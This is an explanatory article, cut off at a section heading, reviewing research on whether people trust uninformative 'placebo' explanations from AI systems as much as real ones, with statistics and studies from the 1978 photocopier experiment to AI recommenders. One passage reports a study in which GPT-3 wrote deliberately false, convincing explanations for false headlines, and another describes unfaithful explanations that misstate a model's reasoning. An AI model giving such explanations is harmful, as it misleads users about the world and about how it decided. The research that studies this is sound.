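# Do people trust placebo explanations from AI systems as much as real ones?

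## What a placebo explanation is and how its effect is measured

A placebo explanation is text or a display that looks like a reason but contains no information about why an AI system gave its output. Many papers call these explanations "placebic". The name comes from medicine, where a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient. Doctors test a drug against a placebo because many patients report feeling better after any treatment at all. Researchers test real explanations against placebo explanations because people may likewise respond to any explanation at all.

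Placebo explanations are used in research on explainable AI, the field that builds methods for showing people why a system produced an answer. Many AI systems reach their answers through calculations too large for anyone to follow. When a model recommends turning down a loan, for example, both the applicant and the bank employee who has to approve the decision want to know why. A major hope in the field is that people who see reasons will know when to believe the system, and researchers can use placebo explanations to test whether they do.

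*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, defines an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". This definition is deliberately broad and doesn't require an explanation to be correct, informative or even intelligible, so it includes placebo explanations.

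Explanations of AI outputs come in several forms. A feature attribution gives a number for each input's share in the result. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used an attribution method called SHAP with a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. SHAP splits each forecast exactly into a base value plus one contribution per input. For example, a forecast of 181 kWh might be a base value of 170, plus 15 for high use last week, minus 4 for a public holiday (illustrative figures). A heatmap shows similar information as colour on the input itself. If a classifier labels a photo "dog", the heatmap might shade the muzzle and ears. A written rationale gives the reason in words. In a chess-teaching experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a computer assistant recommended a move and added, "This forks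 the king and rook with your pawn."

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output. Phillips and colleagues call this explanation accuracy and distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the output was right. Either can occur without the other.

### Five kinds of bad explanation

The experiments use at least five kinds of bad explanation, and it matters which one a given study used.

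The simplest placebo explanations are empty ones. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) wrote some for a nutrition app, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Each sentence had to introduce a justification with a word like "because" or "since", yet contain no information about the algorithm that participants could not infer from the scenario. The empty counterpart to the chess rationale was "This move is the most advantageous", which players already knew because the computer had just recommended the move. Whether an explanation is empty therefore depends on the reader, since the same sentence would inform someone who did not know which move the computer preferred.

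A mismatched explanation is a real explanation taken from another case. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled their written explanations so that every forecast appeared with the text for a different week. Shuffling keeps length, vocabulary and polish the same, whereas an empty sentence is often shorter and vaguer than the real explanation. But a mismatched text makes specific claims, and a careful reader can notice when they contradict the case.

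Random explanations are one form of sham attribution, which uses highlights, feature weights or citations that are random or irrelevant to the output they seem to support. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people judged whether texts were deceptive. Some participants saw words highlighted by an attribution method, and others saw words highlighted at random.

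Unfaithful explanations are harder to spot. Suppose a loan model relies on the applicant's postcode, but the explanation cites income. The explanation is specific, fits the case, and may even support the right decision. Reading it more closely won't reveal that it misrepresents how the model made the decision.

Deliberately false explanations argue for a wrong answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, had the language model GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." for false headlines. For one headline about an event that Planned Parenthood had supposedly announced, the model invented a nationwide bus tour. Unlike an unfaithful explanation, which misleads people about the system, such a text misleads them about the world. It also appears to give the reader plenty of information,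 which an empty explanation by definition does not.

Pooling these kinds can hide effects that run in opposite directions. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that participants in an image-classification experiment underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. People may be put off by an explanation that looks wrong but find nothing to object to in a bland one. Shymanski and colleagues drew this distinction in the chess paper. Their later paper, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), lists the Nourani experiment among studies of placebic explanations, although its closing discussion treats random, misleading and false explanations as a separate matter.

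In these studies, a "real" explanation is informative but only sometimes faithful to what the system did. The nutrition app of Eiband and colleagues was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so its "real" explanations described calculations that never took place. In the chess experiment, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves.

Related research studies sham systems. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people word puzzles and led some of them to believe that an adaptive AI was helping. No AI was involved, but the belief raised people's expectations of their own performance. The whole system was the placebo in that study, whereas a placebo explanation may come from a system that works well and gives only a dummy reason.

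### Trust, reliance and telling right from wrong

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) follows older research on automation in defining trust as an attitude toward an agent under uncertainty and reliance as a behavioural choice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Eiband and colleagues, for instance, asked people how much they agreed with statements such as "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations". Researchers measure reliance by counting how often people accept the system's output.

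People can trust one source more and still rely on another. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed more trust in human experts than in AI, but said they turned to the AI anyway because asking an expert risked embarrassment. Students' accounts of their own habits are weaker evidence than observed behavior, but the explanation is plausible.

Reliance alone does not show whether people relied on the system when it was right. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong. Discrimination is the acceptance rate for correct outputs minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on reliance but zero on discrimination, and someone who rejects everything also scores zero on discrimination. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of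 trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people can separate good advice from bad. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised reliance, but in an exploratory analysis much of the increase came from cases where the AI's prediction was wrong, and the accuracy of people's decisions hardly changed.

Acceptance is also a weak measure because a person who agrees with the system may have reached the same answer alone. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used at least two steps, in which participants first answer unaided, then see the advice and may revise their answer. Researchers can then count how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right kept their answer despite wrong advice.

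Whether people trust placebo explanations as much as real ones may depend on how trust is measured. People might give both the same ratings on a questionnaire, or accept the AI's output equally often, and still be much worse at catching errors when the explanation is a placebo.

### The three-arm design

The basic experiment assigns participants at random to three groups, or arms. All of them do the same task with the same AI outputs. One arm sees no explanation, another sees a placebo explanation, and another sees a real one. Psychologists used this arrangement at a photocopier in 1978, and Eiband and colleagues carried it over to AI. Two differences between arms matter:

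Presence effect = result with a placebo explanation − result with no explanation

Content effect = result with a real explanation − result with a placebo explanation

The effect of an explanation's content and the effect of having something to read add up to the difference between a real explanation and none. An experiment without a placebo arm can measure only that sum. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, for example, defines the behavioural value of an explanation as people's average accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. This is a sensible measure of whether an explanation helps, but it cannot separate the two effects. Eiband and colleagues argued for adding a placebo baseline for this reason.

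In an invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. With no explanation, people accept 75% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. With a placebo explanation, they accept 85% and 55%, and with a real explanation, 90% and 35%.

| Measure (invented figures) | No explanation | Placebo | Real | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
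| Right recommendations accepted | 75% | 85% | 90% | +10 | +5 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (overreliance) | 40% | 55% | 35% | +15 | −20 |
| All recommendations accepted (reliance) | 68% | 79% | 79% | +11 | 0 |
| Discrimination, in points | 35 | 30 | 55 | −5 | +25 |

The reliance row adds up the right and wrong recommendations that people accept. With a placebo, they accept 68 of the 80 right recommendations and 11 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 79. With a real explanation, they accept 72 right and 7 wrong, which is also 79. A researcher who looked only at overall acceptance would correctly conclude that people rely on the system as much with a placebo as with a real explanation, but would miss that they accept 11 wrong recommendations with a placebo, compared with 7 with a real explanation and 8 with none. Compared with no explanation, the placebo makes people more willing to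 accept recommendations and slightly worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Accuracy alone would not show this drop in discrimination. If accepting a right recommendation and rejecting a wrong one both count as correct decisions, people make 72 correct decisions out of 100 with no explanation and 77 with the placebo. Accuracy rises only because four in five recommendations are right, so a general increase in acceptance produces more correct decisions (accepting all 100 would score 80). If half the recommendations were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the placebo would lower accuracy from 67.5% to 65%. Discrimination would still be 35 points with no explanation and 30 with the placebo, because it does not depend on how often the system is right.

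### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Much of the debate depends on claims that placebo and real explanations have equal effects, which experimenters often infer from a statistical test that found no difference. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a higher p-value can occur either because no meaningful difference exists or because one does but the study was too small or its data too noisy to detect it.

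Shymanski and colleagues drew too strong a conclusion from their chess experiment. Its final survey had 32 respondents from the placebo arm and 35 from the arm with real explanations. Their satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly, and the researchers concluded that users were "equally satisfied". But groups of that size can easily miss a moderate difference. The survey also found no significant difference between either kind of explanation and no explanation, so by the same reasoning users would be equally satisfied without any explanation. The researchers had expected explanations to raise satisfaction, and for this comparison they correctly reported only that the data did not support their hypothesis.

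In an equivalence test, researchers assume that the arms differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. They first choose Δ, the smallest difference that would matter. They then usually run two one-sided tests, one to reject the claim that the true difference is −Δ or lower and the other to reject the claim that it is Δ or higher. With *d* for the observed difference and SE for its standard error, the two test statistics are (*d* + Δ)/SE and (*d* − Δ)/SE. If the first is far enough above zero and the second far enough below it, the researchers can reject both claims and may call the arms equivalent within Δ. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly between −Δ and +Δ gives the same result.

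In the invented example, the content effect on overall acceptance was 0. If the researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of 5 points either way would not matter, a 90% interval from −3 to +3 would be good evidence that overall acceptance is practically the same. They would learn very little from an interval from −9 to +9. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that running both an ordinary test and an equivalence test gives four possible outcomes: different, equivalent, undetermined, or both different and equivalent, which happens when a large study detects a real but trivial gap.

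If the equivalence margin Δ is wide enough, almost any two explanations will count as equivalent, but a narrow margin requires many more participants. Tomek and colleagues say that there is no universal rule for choosing Δ, so researchers should state their choice prominently and defend it.

*Beyond Satisfaction*, a study by Shymanski and colleagues that used decisions about when to start drawing Social Security, tested whether placebo and real explanations led to equivalent ratings. It had 63 people per arm and an equivalence margin (Δ) of half a point on a seven-point scale. Of three ratings, only satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent, and only just (p = 0.048). For ratings of how much the explanations helped, the tests established neither a difference (p = 0.091) nor equivalence (p = 0.416). The satisfaction rating averaged people's agreement with statements such as "I enjoyed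 the AI agent", so it is not a close measure of trust.

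## The 1978 photocopier experiment and its replications

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, ran the library photocopier experiment that Eiband and colleagues later adapted. They suspected that people think about what they hear much less than social psychologists assumed. At the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, an experimenter sat at a table with a view of the copier. When someone put papers on the machine, the experimenter walked over just before the person paid and asked to go first. The 120 people approached in this way each heard one of three requests, chosen at random:

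- No reason: "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?"
- Empty reason: the same request, plus "because I have to make copies?"
- Real reason: the same request, plus "because I'm in a rush?"

Sometimes the experimenter had 20 pages to copy instead of 5. Langer and colleagues called the favour small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

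Everyone who wants to use a copier has to make copies, so the empty reason adds no information. People should therefore treat it like no reason at all if they attend to its meaning, and like a real reason if they respond only to its form.

| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason | Presence effect, in points | Content effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) | +33 | less than +1 |
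| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) | 0 | +18 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. The size of the favour mattered more than the wording. Across all three versions of the request, 83% of people agreed to a small favour and 30% to a large one.

### The script account

Langer and colleagues explained the small-favour result with the idea of a script, a routine that people learn from many similar occasions and later follow without thinking. Most people have often heard a small request followed by a reason, and have usually said yes. Eventually, hearing a request in that form is enough for them to agree. Langer and colleagues wrote the script as "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply", where any clause that starts with "because" can serve as Y.

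Langer and colleagues predicted that people would start paying attention again if saying yes took effort or if the request had an unusual form. Waiting for a stranger to copy 20 pages takes some effort, so the theory predicts that people will consider whether the reason is any good.

Two further experiments used letters and memos to test the claim about unusual form. In Experiment 2, the researchers mailed a pointless five-question survey to 40 Manhattan physicians and 40 people from the telephone directory. Some cover letters took a form the researchers considered normal (a signed request or an unsigned demand), while others mixed the two styles. Among physicians, 55% returned the survey after a normal letter and 32% after a mixed one. Among the other recipients, 20% returned it after a normal letter and 37% after a mixed one. The researchers had expected the form to make no difference to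 this group, and suggested afterwards that office workers were used to a different style of letter.

For Experiment 3, the researchers first collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets to see what a normal memo looked like. Most were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked only for its own return to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who got an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who got another form. The researchers reported this difference as significant, but it is significant only on a one-sided test (the two-sided p-value is about 0.08). Neither Experiment 2 nor Experiment 3 varied the reason, so both are evidence about scripts in general but only weak evidence about empty reasons.

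### What popular accounts leave out

Many retellings of the experiment leave out the requests for large favours. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in a 2003 article based on his Nobel lecture, wrote that people rejected the bare request but accepted almost anything that had the general form of an explanation. In the Language Log post *Generalization and truth* (2009), the linguist Mark Liberman compared this claim with the experiment's data. People agreed to 60% of the bare requests for small favours, and they refused 76% of the requests for large favours that came with an empty reason.

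Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, found a similar error in *Magic Words*, a business book by the marketing professor Jonah Berger. The book credits the effect to the word "because" rather than to the reason. Among all 120 people, 37.5% agreed with no reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one. Having any reason (the presence effect) and having a real one instead of an empty one (the content effect) therefore each accounted for 12.5 points, or half of the gain. These figures are rough, since Gelman puts the standard error of each difference at about 11 points.

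### How strong the evidence is

The famous small-favour result rests on a difference of five people, with 9 of 15 agreeing when given no reason and 14 of 15 when given a placebo reason. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of 0.08 that chance alone would divide 23 acceptances and 7 refusals at least this unevenly between two groups of 15. That is just short of significance. Fisher's test is conservative with groups this small, though, and Gelman's simpler calculation puts the gap at slightly more than two standard errors, which would normally count as significant. The result is borderline on both calculations. If two more people in the no-reason group had agreed, Fisher's test would have given p = 0.33.

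Langer and colleagues did report a significant result for small favours, but from a different comparison. Their planned contrast combined the two groups that heard a reason (31 people) and compared them with the 15 people who heard none. The difference is clearer here because 29 of the 31 agreed, and Fisher's test gives p = 0.01. The contrast was a fair test of the script theory, which predicted this pattern, but it tests whether people comply more with some reason than with none. It measures the presence effect plus about half of the content effect, so a persuasive real reason could make it significant even if the empty reason did very little.

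The compliance rates of 93% for the empty reason and 94% for the real one are weak evidence that the two work equally well. The groups had only 15 and 16 people, so a 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −18 to +19 percentage points. The real reason also had almost no room to do better, because only one person refused the empty one.

The evidence for the effort limit is no stronger. For large favours, the contrast between the real reason and the other two requests was not significant at the conventional 0.05 level (p was between 0.05 and 0.10). According to Gelman, the presence effect was 33 points larger for small favours than for large ones, with a standard error of 19 points, so this difference could also be due to chance. The researchers could not fully randomise the size of the favour, because it depended on how many pages the other person had brought. Someone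 with two pages to copy may differ from someone with forty in other ways, such as how rushed they are.

Liberman adds that the request without a reason was also shorter, so length may explain part of the difference. He also suggests that people may have agreed out of pity or bemusement, or because they did not want to argue with someone who talked like that. In each case, they could have noticed that the reason was empty. Langer and colleagues conceded a version of this point, writing that their subjects may have been thinking about something other than what the researchers considered relevant. The experiment recorded only whether people said yes, so it cannot show what they were thinking.

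### Folkes and the later replications

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran four studies to test whether a bad reason works as well as a good one, as it should if any reason will do. She distinguished reasons the asker could control, such as "because I don't want to wait", from reasons the asker could not, such as "because I feel really sick". In Study 1, with 82 people at copying machines, fewer agreed after the controllable reason. Studies 2 and 3, with 42 and 96 people, compared controllable reasons with the requests from 1978. Fewer people again agreed after the controllable reasons, and neither study reproduced the 1978 results. In Study 4, Folkes gave 69 students instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, and concluded from the pattern of their answers that people process such requests in depth.

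These results count against the idea that people ignore what comes after "because". They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that people accept an empty reason, because "I don't want to wait" sounds selfish, while "I have to make copies" is merely bland. The failures to replicate are more direct evidence against that claim, but Study 2 was even smaller than the original experiment, and Folkes described the work as a partial replication.

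Langer and her co-authors replied in the same journal that they saw no reason to change their position: "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." Gelman points out that this claim is much weaker than the one most readers remember. It is also hard to refute unless the theory can predict when people will be mindful. The 1978 paper tried to predict this from how much effort a request takes and whether its form is unusual, so it matters that the evidence for the effort limit is so thin.

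Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, reviewed the later experiments and knew of only one published direct replication, by Key and colleagues in 2009. They also discussed two looser tests, by Slugoski in 1995 and by Pollock and colleagues in 1998. They compared the results using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

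| Experiment | Comparison | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues, 1978 | Reason v none, small favour | 0.87 |
| Langer and colleagues, 1978 | Reason v none, large favour | 0.13 |
| Folkes, 1985 | All reasons pooled v none | −0.03 |
| Slugoski, 1995 | Reason v none, small favour | 0.15 |
| Slugoski, 1995 | Reason v none, large favour | 0.21 |
| Pollock and colleagues, 1998 | Reason v none, small favour | 0.22 |
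| Key and colleagues, 2009 | Empty reason v none | 0.67 |
| Key and colleagues, 2009 | Real reason v none | 0.69 |

The 2009 replication is the best support for the original finding. The empty reason had a fairly large effect, and the real reason added almost nothing. However, the researchers excluded 34 of their 163 participants, about a fifth. The looser tests found much smaller effects (the figure for Pollock and colleagues rises to 0.43 if it includes a group that heard another form of persuasion). In Slugoski's experiment, reasons helped about as much with large favours as with small ones, which contradicts the effort limit. The figure for Folkes is the least useful because it averages reasons that put people off with reasons that won them over.

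Heino and colleagues also ran their own trial, with Finnish vocational students who had agreed to wear a motion sensor for a week. Students who wanted daily text reminders got either plain ones or ones that opened with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". Those who received reasons wore the sensor for an average of 4,550 minutes, compared with 4,480 for the others. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of 0.3 standard deviations (about eight hours over the week) or more in either direction. This is good evidence that "because" has no general effect on behaviour, but weaker evidence about the photocopier experiment, since the students had already agreed to take part and a quarter of those who answered a follow-up question had read the messages on fewer than four mornings.

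These experiments make it plausible that an empty reason sometimes increases compliance with a small request, though probably by less than the 33 percentage points found in 1978. They give little support to the claim that people cannot tell a good reason from a bad one.

### From a stranger's request to an AI's answer

People have applied the copier result to much more serious decisions. *Decisions Made on Autopilot?* (2018), from the Colorado Division of Probation Services, uses it to advise probation officers, but warns that people might respond differently to a request from someone in authority. Judging an AI system's answer differs from the copier situation in other ways too.

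The most important difference from studies of AI explanations is that people at the copier had no right or wrong choice to make. Someone who let a stranger go first after a silly reason lost perhaps a minute. The rate at which people said yes is therefore a rough counterpart to reliance, but the experiment has no counterpart to overreliance or discrimination. It also did not measure trust. An AI system's explanation is supposed to be evidence that its answer is right, whereas "I'm in a rush" is a reason to be kind, which people can act on without believing anything new.

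The person asking to use the photocopier was also physically present. *The Role of the Face Itself in the Face Effect* (2019), which reports one field study and two laboratory experiments, found that people comply with face-to-face requests partly because they worry about the expression they will see if they refuse. The effect was weaker when the person asking had an inexpressive face. A paragraph under a loan recommendation has no face, so it may lack some of what led people to comply at the copier.

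Effort also works differently with AI systems. At the copier, agreeing took more effort than refusing because it meant waiting, and this supposedly made people consider the reason. Accepting an AI system's answer usually takes one click, and most of the effort is in checking it. A long and difficult answer could therefore make people pay less attention to the reasons for it, even when the decision is important.

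Choplin and Stark (2019), in *Whispering sweet nothings*, similarly warn that a salesperson's explanation can lead home loan borrowers to disregard a bad term they have already spotted. Borrowers have strong reasons to be careful with a mortgage, but when Choplin and Stark had a highly financially literate person read a set of loan documents in full, it took more than three hours. They argue that most borrowers cannot process so much material and fall back on shortcuts. If they are right, high stakes alone will not make people examine a reason, because they also need the time and knowledge to do so.

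In one respect, the copier experiment may be closer to everyday work with AI than most laboratory studies. The people at the copier did not know they were in an experiment. Langer and colleagues warned that laboratory participants become self-conscious, which makes them think more and rely less on habit. They also expected scripts to grow stronger with repetition. A volunteer who reads ten AI explanations for a study may therefore examine them more closely than an employee who approves hundreds every week.

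## Written explanations that add no information

When Eiband and colleagues adapted the photocopier experiment to AI, they chose a decision with little at stake, to match the small favours in the original. Each of their 30 participants used a nutrition app on a phone to plan a day's meals for an imaginary mother. She was 47, worked full-time as a nurse and wanted to lose 4 to 6 kg in three months. She liked salad least of all foods and wanted to eat something else if that would not affect the result too much. For each meal the app showed a recommendation and two alternatives, and for lunch it recommended a salad.

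Ten people used the app without explanations, ten with placebo explanations and ten with real ones. Where the app asked for personal details, the placebo text told people to enter their age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The real text added that the algorithm would use the details to calculate figures such as body mass index and minimum calorie intake, and would build the plan from those. The real version also stated how certain the system was about a recommendation. Other pairs of texts were much closer. For the diet goal, the placebo text said that the algorithm would "adjust your plan accordingly", and the real one said only that it would take the goal into account for the plan and its nutritional values. Because some real explanations were hardly more informative than the placebos, the experiment may understate what a good explanation can add.

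| Number of people, out of 10 | No explanation | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agreed with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Agreed or strongly agreed with it | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

On a five-point scale, the median answers to the trust statement were 3, 4 and 5. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small. They concluded that placebo explanations "may" produce similar levels of trust to real ones.

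Whether the trust answers support this depends on how much agreement counts as trust. If any agreement counts, the presence effect is 70 percentage points and the content effect only 10, but if only strong agreement counts, each is 30 points. Having something to read probably did raise trust here, since the number of people who agreed at all rose from 2 to 9 (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.005). The content effect on strong agreement, a rise from 3 people to 6, is much less certain (p = 0.37), and groups of ten are too small to show whether the content mattered as well.

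The answers about understanding are odder. Eight of the ten participants who read placebo explanations agreed that the app's explanations had made the algorithm's workings more understandable, compared with nine of the ten who read real ones. All 30 participants had a background in IT, so one might expect them to notice that "necessary for the algorithm" explains nothing. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that people can feel they understand an algorithm merely because they believe an explanation is available, even if they never open it, and that this feeling can lead to unfounded reliance.

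### The salad nobody wanted

None of the ten people who received no explanation chose the salad, and all ten said this was because the mother disliked it. Four people who received placebo explanations chose it. At first sight, this repeats the photocopier result, with an empty reason leading people to accept something they would otherwise have refused.

But one of the placebo texts did contain information. It stated that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", since the algorithm had calculated it. The part about the algorithm is a placebo, but the promise of the best result is a claim about the choice people had to make. That claim was relevant because the mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it meant giving up too much. The promise was part of the explanation, so people who got no explanation presumably never saw it.

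The participants' own reasons also suggest that the promise of a better result influenced their choices. All four who picked the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. Three others said they knew that the algorithm promised a better result with the salad but did not want to ignore her tastes, and the last three found the information insufficient. A cleaner experiment would have promised everyone the best result and varied only the reason given for it.

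Four people with real explanations also chose the salad, but they gave a different reason, the system's high certainty. Five of the others had noticed the certainty but decided that the salad's advantage over the alternatives was too small to override the mother's wishes. That is a sensible way to use an explanation, and the acceptance rate alone would not have shown it. With only ten people per group, the matching rates are weak evidence that the two kinds of explanation work equally well. The task had no right answer, so nobody can say which group chose better.

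### Satisfaction without learning

The Social Security study by Shymanski and colleagues did have right answers. Social Security is the US state pension, and people who start drawing it later receive higher monthly payments for fewer years. The 189 participants saw invented people, each with an age, lifespan, marital status and basic benefit amount. For each person, they set a slider to the starting age they thought would bring in the most money overall, and then an existing online calculator supplied the best answer.

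Participants first practised on ten scenarios. After each one, everyone saw the best starting age and how many years off they were. An AI agent then gave two of the three groups an explanation. A placebo explanation was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual", which participants could already infer from the screen and the instructions. The real explanation for the same scenario gave a rule they could apply to the next case. It began "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later", and added that waiting would increase the monthly payments. Finally, all three groups worked through ten new scenarios without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

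On these new scenarios, people who had read real explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years after placebo explanations and 2.87 after none. The content effect of about half a year was statistically significant (p = 0.0025). Placebo explanations did not help people learn. The presence effect was 0.18 years in the wrong direction, and an equivalence test indicated that the true difference between placebo and no explanation was less than half a year (p = 0.036).

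The advantage of real explanations over none is less certain. The two groups' errors did not differ significantly in size (p = 0.073), but their bonus payments, which were the same for all errors of four years or more, did (p = 0.036). The group with real explanations was also already ahead during practice, with an average error of 2.95 years against 3.36 for the placebo group. Its error then fell by 0.43 years between practice and test, not much more than the placebo group's 0.31. The early lead makes sense if the explanations helped from the second practice scenario onwards, but a test before practice would have shown directly whether they did.

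People's satisfaction with the agent did not reflect this difference in learning. Ratings of the placebo agent and the real one were equivalent, though only narrowly. Two of the three statements behind the rating were about enjoyment, and people can enjoy working with an agent without learning from it.

The people without explanations did not rate the agent, so the presence effect can't be calculated for that rating. All three groups did rate the practice section, and placebo explanations did not make people significantly more satisfied with it than no explanation did (p = 0.61). Shymanski and colleagues had predicted that they would, reasoning that people would see any explanation as an attempt to help. If neither kind of explanation does much for satisfaction, placebo and real explanations will get similar ratings even if people can tell them apart.

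There are some signs that people could tell whether the explanations helped. Participants rated the real explanations 0.30 standard deviations more helpful than the placebo ones, though this difference was not significant. Across both groups, those who found the explanations more helpful also made smaller errors on the test (a correlation of −0.32). But participants answered the survey after seeing their errors during the test, so some who did badly may have blamed the explanations.

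These results don't directly show whether placebo explanations make people accept doubtful advice. The agent was always right, and participants saw the correct answer before they read the explanation, so they never had to decide whether to accept the agent's advice.

The earlier chess study by Shymanski and colleagues found a similar gap between satisfaction and learning. Players scored higher for solving puzzles faster and in fewer moves. During practice, when the assistant recommended a move after each mistake, the placebo group scored higher than the group without explanations (0.130 against 0.119). On test puzzles without help, the placebo group's score fell to 0.102, below the scores of players who had read no explanations (0.110) or real ones (0.129).

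The researchers suggest that placebo explanations made players confident in the assistant and in themselves, and that this confidence proved misplaced when they had to play alone. That is plausible, but the study did not measure confidence. The test scores also come from only 208 of 371 attempts, because the researchers removed attempts that were unfinished, had many mistakes or took more than five minutes. Informative explanations do not always improve performance either. Lukassen and colleagues found that language models judged forecasts about equally well with real, shuffled or no explanations.

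### What students said and what they clicked

*Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (Ooge, Kato and Verbert) measured both trust and acceptance, using a working recommender. The 37 participants, aged 13 to 18, solved maths exercises on a website called Wiski. After each exercise, the site recommended three more, chosen by comparing their difficulty with the past results of the student and of similar students. Students could take a recommendation or go back to a list and choose for themselves.

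The 12 students in the placebo group read that an exercise "is recommended because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". Another 12 read that the exercise matched their level, and saw an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how many their peers had needed. The remaining 13 saw only the recommendations. After five exercises, everyone filled in a questionnaire.

Placebo explanations did not significantly raise trust on any measure compared with no explanation, which conflicts with the result from the nutrition app. But they seemed to affect what students clicked. Students without explanations accepted fewer recommendations than those with placebo explanations (p = 0.039 on a one-sided test) and those with real ones (p = 0.007). Ooge and colleagues suggest that students without explanations went back to the list because it labelled each exercise as easy, average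 or hard, which is a kind of explanation. If that is right, placebo explanations may have led students to accept more recommendations by stopping them from looking for better information.

Students given real explanations scored higher than those given placebo explanations when the researchers averaged several kinds of question about trust (p = 0.013). But they did not agree more strongly with the statement "I trust Wiski to recommend me math exercises". If anything, the placebo group agreed with it more. This is probably because the average measured more than trust. It included questions about whether Wiski explained its recommendations well enough and whether it took the student's level into account. Students who saw the real explanation had just read that Wiski considered their level, so they could say so without trusting the site any more than before.

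Students reacted differently to the same sentence. One complained that Wiski "just says calculated by the algorithm". Another wrote, "Wiski says that the algorithm recommends the next exercise thus I trust the algorithm." Two students in the group without explanations seemed to believe that they had received some.

Eiband and colleagues suggested showing new users placebo explanations until a system has enough data for real ones. Ooge and colleagues advise against this because the placebo group in the Wiski experiment gave the site the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity. Their caution seems reasonable, but neither rating was significantly lower than in the group without explanations.

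Several differences may explain why the nutrition app and Wiski gave different results for trust. The two groups of participants were tiny, and they differed in age and background. The nutrition app's placebo text had several sentences, one of which promised the best result, while Wiski showed the same bare sentence after every exercise. Participants may have noticed by the fifth time that it explained nothing.

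### Reasons from people and reasons from machines

An empty reason may also work better if it seems to come from a person. For *In AI We Trust?*, Liu (2021) had 491 people use a website that posed as an AI system for detecting fake news or assessing personality. Liu told some participants that the system followed rules made by humans, and others that it had learned its rules from data. Within each group, people saw no explanation, a placebo explanation or a real one.

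People sensed less of a human presence behind the system that had learned its own rules, which made them more uncertain and less trusting. Explanations reduced uncertainty and raised trust, but in different ways for the two kinds of system. In their review of this work, Shymanski and colleagues write that the placebo explanations helped when they seemed to come from a human but not when they seemed to come from a machine. That wording can mislead, because Liu compared two AI systems with different kinds of rules, and nobody in the experiment got advice from a human.

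Shymanski and colleagues also describe an experiment on comment moderation at a news website that did compare human and AI moderators. Placebo explanations for deleting comments made human moderators seem less biased but did not change how biased AI moderators seemed. Real explanations, by contrast, reduced suspicion of political motives only when the moderator was an AI.

A possible explanation is that readers give people the benefit of the doubt. If a human moderator gives a vague reason, readers can assume that the moderator looked at the comment and had a better reason in mind. They may not assume this of a program. This would also fit the photocopier experiment, where someone gave the empty reason in person. It fits the nutrition app less well, because trust rose sharply even though the placebo texts mentioned only "the algorithm". It is also unclear whether people would give the same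 benefit of the doubt to a chatbot that writes like a person.

### When some of the advice is wrong

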